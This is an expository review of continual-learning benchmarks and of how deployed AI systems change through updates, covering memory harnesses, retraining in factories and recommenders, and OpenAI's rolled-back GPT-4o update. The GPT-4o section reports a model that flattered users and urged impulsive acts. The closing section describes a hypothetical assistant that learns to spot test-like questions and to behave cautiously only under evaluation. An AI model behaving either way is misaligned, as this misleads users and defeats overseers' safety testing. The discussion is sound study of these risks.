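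The simplest harness keeps the whole conversation in the model's input, an approach researchers call in-context learning. Others have the model write notes, or use a separate program to extract facts and look them up later. When the record grows too long for the input, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

A benchmark has to specify which of these methods an agent may use and when its memory is wiped. The first part of the benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 30 workdays. Files persist between questions within a day, and each question comes with the result of the previous one. The harness can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how agents acquire skills in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the standard setup and a near-perfect score with a custom one, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%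 on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The test also counts an agent's actions to measure how much experience it needed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) consists of six sequences of related problems. Each sequence contains something hidden that an agent can discover in earlier problems and use in later ones.

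| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true channels |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two code repositories | Where things are and how to run the tests | Fewer steps to a working fix |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets on an invented disease | What predicts survival across studies | Better predictions than a simple average |
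| Database questions | 40 questions | How the database stores its data | Fewer queries per correct answer |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years of a furniture retailer | Growth rates by product and city | Smaller forecast error |

Each sequence had to meet three conditions. Agents had to start well below the maximum because they lacked knowledge specific to the task, so that a better-trained model couldn't simply know the answers. The problems had to share a hidden structure, and the early problems had to give agents enough feedback to work it out. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

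In the database sequence, an agent answers questions about product reviews without a description of the database. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The reward for a correct answer is 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, so an agent that uses three gets 0.8. A wrong answer gets 0. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other product groups. An agent that remembers such details needs fewer queries on later questions.

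After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge out of date. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. One table becomes a "legacy" copy with missing rows, and a new table replaces it. Musical-instrument reviews get separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear. Because some old queries still run and return plausible but outdated answers, an agent that trusts its notes can do worse than one without notes. The marketplace's investigator would have the same problem if the payment processor changed how it records refunds.

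### Gain and the first results

A high total reward can come from a capable model that learned nothing during the test. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system on the same problems in two ways, once with its accumulated experience and once with that experience erased before every problem. The gain on problem *t* is

*g*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(with experience) − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(erased)

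A hard problem lowers both terms, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. To compare sequences with different reward scales, they divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward when erased) / (maximum reward − average reward when erased)

For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.053 out of 40 points on the 40 database questions. It earned 8.2 points when its memory was erased before each question, so its gain was 13.853 points. The largest possible gain was 31.8 points, so its normalised gain was 13.853/31.8, or 43.6%.

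The table gives averages over the six sequences for systems built on two of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. Normalised reward uses the same formula, except that the reference for every system is GPT-5.4 with its memory erased. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a list of strategies and updates it after each problem.

| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run |
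|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full conversation | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full conversation | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14 |

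Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation had the highest gain and reward of the 12 systems in the study. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the conversation beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE, but Mem0 had the same gain as the full conversation with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code's results overlap with the top system's. The intervals are also too narrow because they leave out random variation in the erased runs, which each system did only once.

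The leader's average normalised gain depends heavily on the sales forecasting sequence, where its gain was 71%. Its gain was 23% to 25% on the database, radio and bug-fixing sequences, 7% on the disease studies and 3% on poker. Without sales forecasting, the average falls from 25% to 16%.

Logs of the runs contain some clear failures to learn. In one sales run, the agent let the latest result outweigh everything it had seen before. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York and forecast no growth for five years. A year later, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

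Asawa and colleagues also separate the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, which reflects retained knowledge, from the gain on the problems that follow. In the database sequence, only one question per run comes directly after the migration, so there is very little data for measuring retained knowledge.

These models are no longer the strongest. A July 2026 copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed 12 systems. The same system led with a gain of 24.1%, tied with Claude Code. Results for newer models come mostly from other tests.

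### Why the tasks have to be related

Researchers already have many thousands of test questions for language models, and the easiest way to make a sequence is to ask them one after another. Suppose an agent answers a question on tax law, then one on chemistry, and then fixes a bug. Nothing it learns from the tax question will help it fix the bug, so its gain from earlier tasks will be close to zero however good it is at learning. Its total score will reflect what it could do beforehand, and the score may rise only because the easier questions came later.

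*AgentCL* similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for often using task sequences without much analysis of how the tasks relate. It controls those relations in its own sequences, which cover coding, research and reasoning.

Tasks from an existing benchmark can test whether an agent learns, provided the tasks are related. Asawa and colleagues say that their conditions rule out sequences made from existing benchmarks, but all 19 bugs in their own bug-fixing sequence come from SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. The sequence can still test learning because the bugs come from only two repositories and follow one another closely in time, so work on one can help with the next. The drawback of old public tasks is that a model may have memorized the code during training, which leaves less to learn.

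Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the task sequences in *ContinualSkillBench* from existing tests. They collected about 30,000 tasks and used a language model to label the skills each task needs and to judge which tasks might help with which others. The benchmark has 100 ordered tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can write or revise "skills", which are reusable instructions stored as files.

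Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Experience raised the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and the average rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill files made little difference on average. In a comparison of two models in three fields, the average score was 0.469 with memory erased, 0.585 when the agent kept its conversation and feedback, and 0.582 when it also maintained skill files. The files tended to help on tasks with one exact answer and to hurt on open-ended ones.

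Some of this improvement may have little to do with skills. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86%, but the feedback may have taught it how to phrase its answers rather than more about medicine. Giving the erased runs a few examples of correctly phrased answers would distinguish between these explanations. The tasks were also only slightly more connected than in a random order. In one check, 25.7% of the skills a task needed had come up in the previous five tasks, compared with 20.4% after shuffling.

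### Sequences that unlock level by level

The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task has five levels, which are separate assignments in the same job. Later levels build on earlier work, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one setting, an agent that fails a level gets feedback and a second attempt. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

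An agent that never learns could produce almost the same figures. If it had a 75% chance of passing any level that it reached, it would complete all five in 0.75<sup>5</sup> = 23.7% of tasks. It would pass (0.75 + 0.75<sup>2</sup> + 0.75<sup>3</sup> + 0.75<sup>4</sup> + 0.75<sup>5</sup>)/5 = 45.8% of levels. The benefit of the second attempt doesn't measure accumulated learning either, because it combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of an extra chance to pass.

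Testers could use the exam to measure learning. They can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs, so they could give the same level to an agent that had worked through the earlier ones and to one that had not, then compare the scores.

### Faster work without better results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of an agent that does machine learning research. Each copy works through a sequence of three to five related datasets, usually with 30 minutes to build the best model it can for each one. One copy keeps its conversation and files between datasets, while the other starts afresh each time. The datasets have neutral names so that agents cannot recognise them and recall a known solution.

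Besides the final result, Qin and colleagues calculate a search score, which is the best result so far averaged over the available time. Suppose two agents have 30 minutes and each produces a single result of 0.8. An agent that produces it after 6 minutes has a search score of 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64, while one that takes 15 minutes scores 0.40.

The table gives results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the effect of keeping experience.

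| Model | Final result, fresh start | Change in final result | Change in search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. On average, agents with experience led those without it by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the end. Most of the lead came from producing a first working solution earlier. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first 9.2 minutes earlier. When Qin and colleagues measured only the improvement after the first working solution, the agents with experience did worse than those without it.

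The smaller search gains are uncertain. The full comparison was repeated only with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose search gain varied by up to 7.1 points over three runs, more than its average gain of 6.1. Still, recording speed as well as final results revealed a benefit that matters to a team with little time. Speed alone would have suggested that the agents had become better researchers.

### Practising one game

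Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether agents improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards. Its July 2026 report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over as many as 30 games. They completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 out of 21. The agents made poor use of their practice, often trying only a few types of card deck.

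This conclusion was out of date within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a revised test in which an agent plays eight practice games, then two that count, and keeps the better score. The learning score is that score minus the better of two games from a separate run without practice. Both figures are the best of two attempts, so the practice games do not give the agent more chances at a lucky score. By October 2026, practice had raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting and other leading models' scores by two to three. In July, learning scores had been close to zero or negative.

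The scores also depend on the harness. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction after 250,000 tokens with compaction near each model's input limit. Earlier compaction lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points but raised GPT-5.5's by 13.3. An outside audit found that agents let contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes pile up in their notes. Epoch AI chose not to force agents to reorganise their notes, because it wants to measure whether they do so on their own.

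GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher with the help of one card that let it skip much of the game's planning. Epoch AI banned the card in September to keep the test broad. The ban is reasonable, but it removes a real case of discovery. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. Several other models scored about the same with and without the card, so Epoch AI expects older results to remain comparable.

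Epoch AI also paid 15 people to learn the game, and 13 finished. Leading models now score above the median person on average. The models' learning scores are harder to compare with people's. A person can't start again without experience, so Epoch AI compares each person's first two games with their last two. People knew that the first games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them and appeared to learn more than they did.

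### When gain misleads

An agent can show a large gain because it started with a very poor score. In the disease studies of *Continual Learning Bench*, a score of zero means an agent did no better than predicting the same average survival for every group of patients. The table compares three of the systems.

| System | Memory erased | With experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, own notes | −1.579 | −0.784 | +0.795 |
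| Sonnet 4.6, full conversation | 0.577 | 0.762 | +0.185 |
| GPT-5.4, full conversation | 0.994 | 0.957 | −0.037 |

Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the highest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest reward, so a hospital that chose a system by its gain would have picked the worst one. Even with its experience, it predicted survival worse than a simple average would have. The same model started with a much higher reward when it had a full conversation, so the note-taking setup probably caused the low starting reward.

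Strong models have little room to improve. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from experience, but its final score of 77.9 was below Opus 5's 79.0, even though experience had slightly lowered Opus 5's result. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. In *ContinualSkillBench*, GPT-4o had the lowest scores without experience but gained less than GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote fewer skill files and used them more often.

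Normalised gain adjusts for how much room there is to improve, but it is unstable when the reward without experience is near the maximum. With a maximum of 1, a rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 both count as 50%. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 counts as −200%, enough to cancel four gains of 50% on other tasks. Benchmarks should therefore report the rewards with and without experience alongside the gain.

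A gain can also come from something other than a relevant lesson. On one series of forecasting tasks, Qin and colleagues gave some agents written summaries of earlier experiments from the same series, gave others summaries from unrelated tasks, and gave a third group none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated summaries improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. General advice or a more careful approach could explain this. Benchmark designers can check for this effect by adding a run with irrelevant experience.

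### Whether rounds of optimisation add up

Developers also improve agents between tasks by rewriting their instructions, tools or harness code, and optimisers now automate this. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether a second round of these changes adds to the first or undoes it. They used 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. Each optimiser first improved an agent on 12 tasks, then had a second round with ten new ones added. The model, GPT-5.5, stayed the same.

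GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and Meta Harness edits the agent's code. RELAI-VCL can change either, but it rejects any change that makes the agent fail tasks it used to solve. Each agent attempted each task twice. The table shows the number of successful attempts, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Optimiser | First 12 tasks, after round 1 (of 24) | Ten new tasks, before round 2 (of 20) | All 22 tasks, before round 2 (of 44) | All 22 tasks, after round 2 (of 44) |
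|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both kept improving and carried its improvement over to new tasks. But its second round added just two successful attempts out of 44, which could easily be chance. They also credit it with the best transfer to new tasks, but their figure includes the 12 tasks it had already practised on. On the ten new tasks alone, Meta Harness did slightly better. All three researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, which is another reason to wait for a larger, independent test.

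GEPA's results are still a useful warning, because it improved on the tasks it had practised but did worse than the original agent on new ones. Its instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second, and they included details of particular tasks. The second-round score covers only tasks used for optimisation, so it can't show whether GEPA again did worse on new tasks. A better test would hold out new tasks after every round and run for many more rounds.

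### What is still unknown about weight updates

None of the results above come from agents that changed their weights during the test. Asawa and colleagues allow weight changes but didn't try them, and the *Continual Learning Exam* kept the weights frozen. *MetaClaw* is a possible starting point for testing such agents, since Wang and colleagues describe its agent as combining stored skills with occasional further training.

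Gain would be easy to define for a system that updates its weights, because the erased run would use the original weights for every problem. A bigger obstacle is that the sequences are short. Those in *Continual Learning Bench* have 12 to 120 problems, whereas each monthly update in the larger TiC-LM run trained on about 2.9 billion tokens. A few dozen problems may be enough for an agent to write useful notes but are unlikely to resemble the data for a scheduled update.

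These tests also reveal little about forgetting, because most of the sequences never return to earlier conditions, though the poker sequence brings back two earlier opponents. Unlike a bad note, which can be deleted, a weight update can damage abilities unrelated to the new data. Training on the TRACE tasks, for example, nearly wiped out a model's ability to do school mathematics. A test of weight updates therefore also needs questions from outside the sequence.

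Many agents will have both kinds of learning, with notes that build up every day and a new model every few months. When a new model arrives, the existing notes come from work with the old one. Suppose the marketplace's old model resolves 50% of disputes without notes and 62% with them, while the new one resolves 60% without notes and 64% with them. A test without notes would show an improvement of ten percentage points, but the marketplace would get only two. Some notes may describe mistakes the new model no longer makes, and others may make it use methods it no longer needs. To measure how much an update helps users, a benchmark should run both versions with and without the same notes.

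## Observations of deployed systems that are updated

All the tests above simulate updates, even when the data are real. Companies that run updated systems see the effects of real updates, but they publish little about them, and most accounts come from their own staff. These accounts rarely include a proper comparison, but they show which parts of real use the benchmarks leave out.

### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

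Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to predict when a machine will need repair. Machines wear out, get new tools and switch between products, so a model of their behaviour needs regular updates. Researchers outside the industry have little data to work with. Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* that most publications test on a single dataset, usually one that is not public. They mention two public datasets judged good enough for benchmarks in an earlier review: NASA's simulated jet-engine failures and the storage company Backblaze's records of failing hard drives.

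In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) had access to data from the engineering company Bosch. They assume that a factory often cannot keep its old data because of the volume, the rules on data or the limits of its systems. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), describes ReCL, their method for working around this problem.

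ReCL recovers old training data from the network itself. In certain types of network, training brings the weights *θ* close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. An example's gradient describes how the network's output Φ for that example would respond to a small change in each weight. ReCL starts from random inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and adjusts them, along with their coefficients *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>, to make this quantity as small as possible:

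‖*θ* − Σ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>*θ*</sub>Φ(*θ*; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)‖²

The resulting inputs resemble the old data. ReCL mixes them with the new data in the next update, which amounts to replay without storing old examples.

The 2026 paper reports large gains in every experiment. The experiments used standard image collections, a public industrial dataset, Bosch sensor features from a high-volume precision-machining process, and a stream of Bosch machine data. The 2024 experiments compared existing methods such as EWC with and without ReCL, in a setting where keeping all the old data was impossible.

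A company that can keep its data has less to gain from recreating it. It can replay real examples instead of imitations, or retrain from scratch on everything, which Hurtado and colleagues call a common solution until the data grow too large. ReCL also uses extra computation to save storage. For each new task, the 2024 version reconstructs as many examples as all the earlier tasks contained, so over ten equal tasks it reconstructs 45 tasks' worth of data. At the storage prices that Prabhu and colleagues quote, keeping the originals would usually be cheaper. If a rule requires the company to delete old data, recovering that data from the model's weights may break the same rule. An industrial benchmark should therefore test each method with and without access to old data.

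### How models age when nobody updates them

To choose an update schedule, a team needs to know how its model decays without one. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network) on 32 dated datasets from weather, hospitals, airlines and finance. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picks a random date *t*<sub>0</sub>, trains a model on the year before it and tests the model on data from d*T* days later. The measure is the relative error

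*E*<sub>rel</sub>(d*T*) = MSE(*t*<sub>0</sub> + d*T*) / MSE(*t*<sub>0</sub>)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but in different ways:

- In gradual decay, the error rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back for a while.
- In explosive decay, the error stays low for a long time and then shoots up. One neural network failed in this way after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model on the same data stayed accurate.
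- Sometimes the typical error hardly changes but the gap between good and bad cases widens, so users get less reliable predictions than the average suggests.
- Some errors rise and fall over 365 days. This happened even with flight delays and hospital waiting times that had no visible seasonal pattern.

The amount of training data also affected how error changed over time. On the weather data, error had a stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks for a neural network trained on three months of data than for one trained on a full year.

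In a benchmark that covers less than a year, the seasonal pattern would look like steady ageing. A model trained in spring may perform worse by autumn and recover by the following spring without any update. Explosive decay is a problem for fixed retraining schedules because it can occur without warning after a year of good results.

A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the inputs or the correct answers change. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from shifts in the data, on the grounds that some models stayed accurate on drifting data and others failed on data that looked stable. They made sure that the predicted quantity had no abrupt jumps, but this does not rule out shifts in the inputs or in their relationship to the answers. Their experiment does confirm Ozechi's finding that the damage from a shift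 depends on the model.

The 91% figure also comes from a narrow range of data. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are delays at American airports and 11 are share prices, while all the weather data come from one city and all the hospital data from one hospital. The study gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. It replays old records, so the correct answers are available at once and predictions don't affect what happens next. It also doesn't compare the models with retrained ones, so it can't show how much of the lost performance an update would have recovered.

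### How often companies retrain

Katz (2026), who works at Airbnb, writes in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* that companies often retrain on a fixed calendar even when the need for retraining and its cost vary. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* notes that advertising, recommendation and trading systems sometimes update after every batch of data, so the question becomes how much to learn from each observation. In chip production, the method in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts after every wafer by adjusting two small add-ons while the main model stays fixed. It had the best average rank on two real production datasets.

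Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. They work for Liveline Technologies, whose system has controlled production in several automotive factories since 2023. The system uses two models for each product. One predicts how the production process will respond to the machine's settings, and the other learns which settings to choose by trying them on the first. When the first model changes, the second must be updated too. The benchmarks above don't include this dependence.

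Each week, the company's software checks whether any model needs retraining. A product averages 3.2 retraining cycles per quarter, or about one every four weeks. Falling performance triggers 32% of the cycles, and changes to equipment or processes trigger 68%. The paper also describes a third trigger, the arrival of enough new data, but the first two shares already add up to 100%. Retrained models pass a test on held-out production runs 78% of the time. If that rate applies to whole cycles, a product gets about 2.5 new versions per quarter.

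About two-thirds of the cycles thus follow a known event at the factory, such as a new tool or a maintenance stop. The retraining rules that Regol and colleagues compared must detect such events from the data. In a factory, the maintenance log may be a better trigger than any statistical test, so a benchmark should give methods access to it.

Gu and colleagues did not compare different frequencies, so their figures describe what the company does and are no evidence that it is the best choice. The figures come from internal dashboards. When the software chooses between new control models, half of each model's score depends on how close it stays to the settings operators already use. The company switched off this part of the score at one factory for six months. Operators then reportedly overrode 23% of the new models, although all had met the accuracy thresholds. That percentage cannot be right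 as stated, because the trial covered 15 models and no whole number out of 15 gives 23%. Even so, some updates that passed their tests were of little use because operators refused them.

Parts of one system can also change at different times. *TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation model at the video service Tubi. The model has a token for each of about 100,000 titles, and the company refreshes these tokens roughly once a month. Until the next refresh, the model treats a new title as "unknown". To prepare the model for this, the researchers replace one title in 1,000 with the unknown token during training. A benchmark that updates everything on the same day would not reproduce this lag.

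In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose an offline test that measures the retention and plasticity of recommenders under repeated retraining.

### Updates to ChatGPT

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early attempt to measure changes in a language model service. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions and found that the share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that much of this drop came from the format of the answers, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and code with these marks failed the test. In another test, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and at first all the numbers were prime. A version that switched its usual answer from yes to no would therefore seem to have lost nearly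 all its ability.

The change of format still mattered to some users. For a program that ran GPT-4's code automatically, each newly unusable answer was a negative flip. A few lines of code can strip the formatting marks, but restoring a lost ability requires a better model, so a benchmark should score such answers both as delivered and with the marks removed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of a failed update, written by the company that tested it.

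The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The table shows what the pre-release checks found and what OpenAI said it would change.

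| Check | Before the release | Promised change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy | Add a sycophancy test and broaden the rest |
| Safety tests that can block a release | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users | Let problems of behaviour block a release too |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version | Users seemed to like it | Improve the test and sometimes add a trial with volunteers |
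| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Give such judgements more weight, even against good metrics |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

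OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The service that received the faulty update had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own model specification, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had written down the requirement but released the update without a test for it. A team can avoid this by checking before each update that every requirement in its specification has at least one test.

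OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the new version was, so outsiders cannot judge how large a regression the tests missed. Outsiders' own investigations were crude. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found wording that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI changed both the prompt and the model within two days, so comparing the prompts cannot show how much each change contributed.

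### Late and missing labels

Late labels, which most benchmarks leave out, can affect what users see. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a live test at the music service Spotify of two ways to estimate how well a recommendation holds listeners' interest in the long term. The old method had to wait for the full outcome, so it gave all newer content the same default score. The new method learned from partial feedback as it came in and brought large benefits. A benchmark that revealed the final outcome at once would have hidden this advantage.

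Late labels also delay the discovery that an update has gone wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* models this with two clocks. Checks that use only the inputs run on current data, while anything that depends on labels lags by the label delay. If labels take two weeks, the marketplace's measure of accuracy on 10 March covers payments up to 24 February. It does not yet show a fault that began on 1 March, although a check on the inputs might catch that fault on the first day.

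The same lag affects canary releases, in which a new version first handles a small share of the traffic. The team can't compare the accuracy of the two versions until the labels arrive, so the canary stage delays good versions as well as bad ones. In tests on 13 data streams, where one retraining counted no more than one wrong prediction, dropping the canary stage improved the overall result on 11. This result is poor guidance for a service like ChatGPT, because the calculation weights all errors equally and may not count sycophancy as an error.

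Some of the labels needed to evaluate deployed systems never become available. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that users of a live recommender complained about outdated items too rarely for an A/B test to detect a difference. The researchers instead measured staleness by rating weekly samples of the items each group of users received over four weeks. In predictive maintenance, the label is missing after a timely repair because nobody finds out when the old part would have failed.

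Outsiders can seldom reproduce such delays, because the dates on which labels arrived are usually only in the operator's logs.

### Models that influence their own data

Deployed models can influence their own training data, an effect missing from replays of archived data such as malware. For example, users rated GPT-4o's responses, and OpenAI used such ratings in training. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers, because user feedback can favour them. It has not published an experiment that separates this effect from those of the other changes in the update.

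Recommenders face the same problem, because people mostly watch what the service shows them. A film in a prominent row gets more views than it would elsewhere, and a new model could wrongly attribute the extra views to the film's appeal. Salle and colleagues hide the row from their model in a tenth of the training cases so that it learns to score a title separately from its position. This can't correct for titles that the old system never showed.

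Results on recorded data may therefore differ from results with live users. In offline tests, the Tubi model beat specialised models at ranking titles, rows of titles and search results. In live tests, it raised viewing time from search by 3.9% and from rows by 0.30%, but the 0.14% rise for individual titles was not statistically significant. The old system's influence on the records is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the offline tests compared the model with published methods, while the live tests compared it with Tubi's own production system, which the company had refined over time.

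The best way to measure how an update affects users is to keep some of them on the old version. In *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, the researchers turned off both of their new filters for one group of users for two months. Users who kept the filters dismissed fewer items and saw a slightly more varied feed. This is the live equivalent of comparing two versions in one column of the evaluation matrix, because both versions are used over the same period. It does not capture every feedback effect, because data from both groups may be used to train the next version. Only the operator can assign users to versions, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to report.

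### Irregular releases and changing use

Updates to deployed systems sometimes fail or are reversed, whereas most benchmarks assume that each new model replaces the last in a series M1, M2, M3. Liveline's factories retrain their models when equipment changes, and about a fifth of the new models fail their tests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, then replaced the latest version with an earlier one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* cites interviews with engineers who describe such reversals as routine. A benchmark should therefore allow for failed updates and returns to earlier versions, and keep scoring whichever version is in service.

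Outsiders often do not know when a system was updated. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle updates. Without a dated record of changes to the model and its system prompt, an outsider who sees different answers in March and June cannot tell how many changes were made or which one caused the difference.

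The tasks people give a system can change too. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This shift in the mix of tasks made sycophancy more dangerous, even for an unchanged model. The evidence is one company's statement, without figures. In factories, the correct answer itself can change. For example, a scratch that passed inspection last year may count as a defect this year. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defective products in images, lists evolving quality standards, new inspection hardware and long-term changes in labels among what it does not capture.

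Outsiders can rarely measure such changes because the evidence is in private conversations and company records. Tubi, for example, does not share its records of individual viewers. Operators could still publish monthly totals for each broad type of use, along with the dates of their model releases. Benchmark designers could then vary the mix of test questions to match these totals and update the models at realistic times, without seeing anyone's conversations.

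## Expert judgement and rules on safety tests of models that change

An update can change which requests a model will carry out as well as how accurate it is. Before releasing a chatbot, developers test whether it refuses harmful requests, how much dangerous knowledge it can supply and whether it deceives people. The results apply only to the version tested. Suppose that in testing, the marketplace's support assistant refuses to explain how criminals check whether stolen cards work. The company then fine-tunes it on a year of friendly support chats in which staff answered nearly every question. The new version may answer that question too.

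### How safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers currently train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so people use the same model that the testers examined. It argues that a model that changed its weights while serving users would drift from the tested version, and no new release would prompt another test.

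The post describes how this could happen to a hypothetical coding assistant. The assistant could pick up knowledge of software attacks from security researchers with legitimate questions. It could learn to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often have an honest reason. It could also learn to recognise test-like questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones, so testers would measure only how it behaves in tests.

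One proposed remedy is a drift limit, which would require a new test if the model in service moved more than a set distance from the tested version. Update logs would help investigators determine whether a harm came from the original training or from later learning. Developers could also separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and regulators could monitor a model continuously instead of approving it once. None of these proposals is fully developed, and the post does not specify how to measure the distance or how much to allow.

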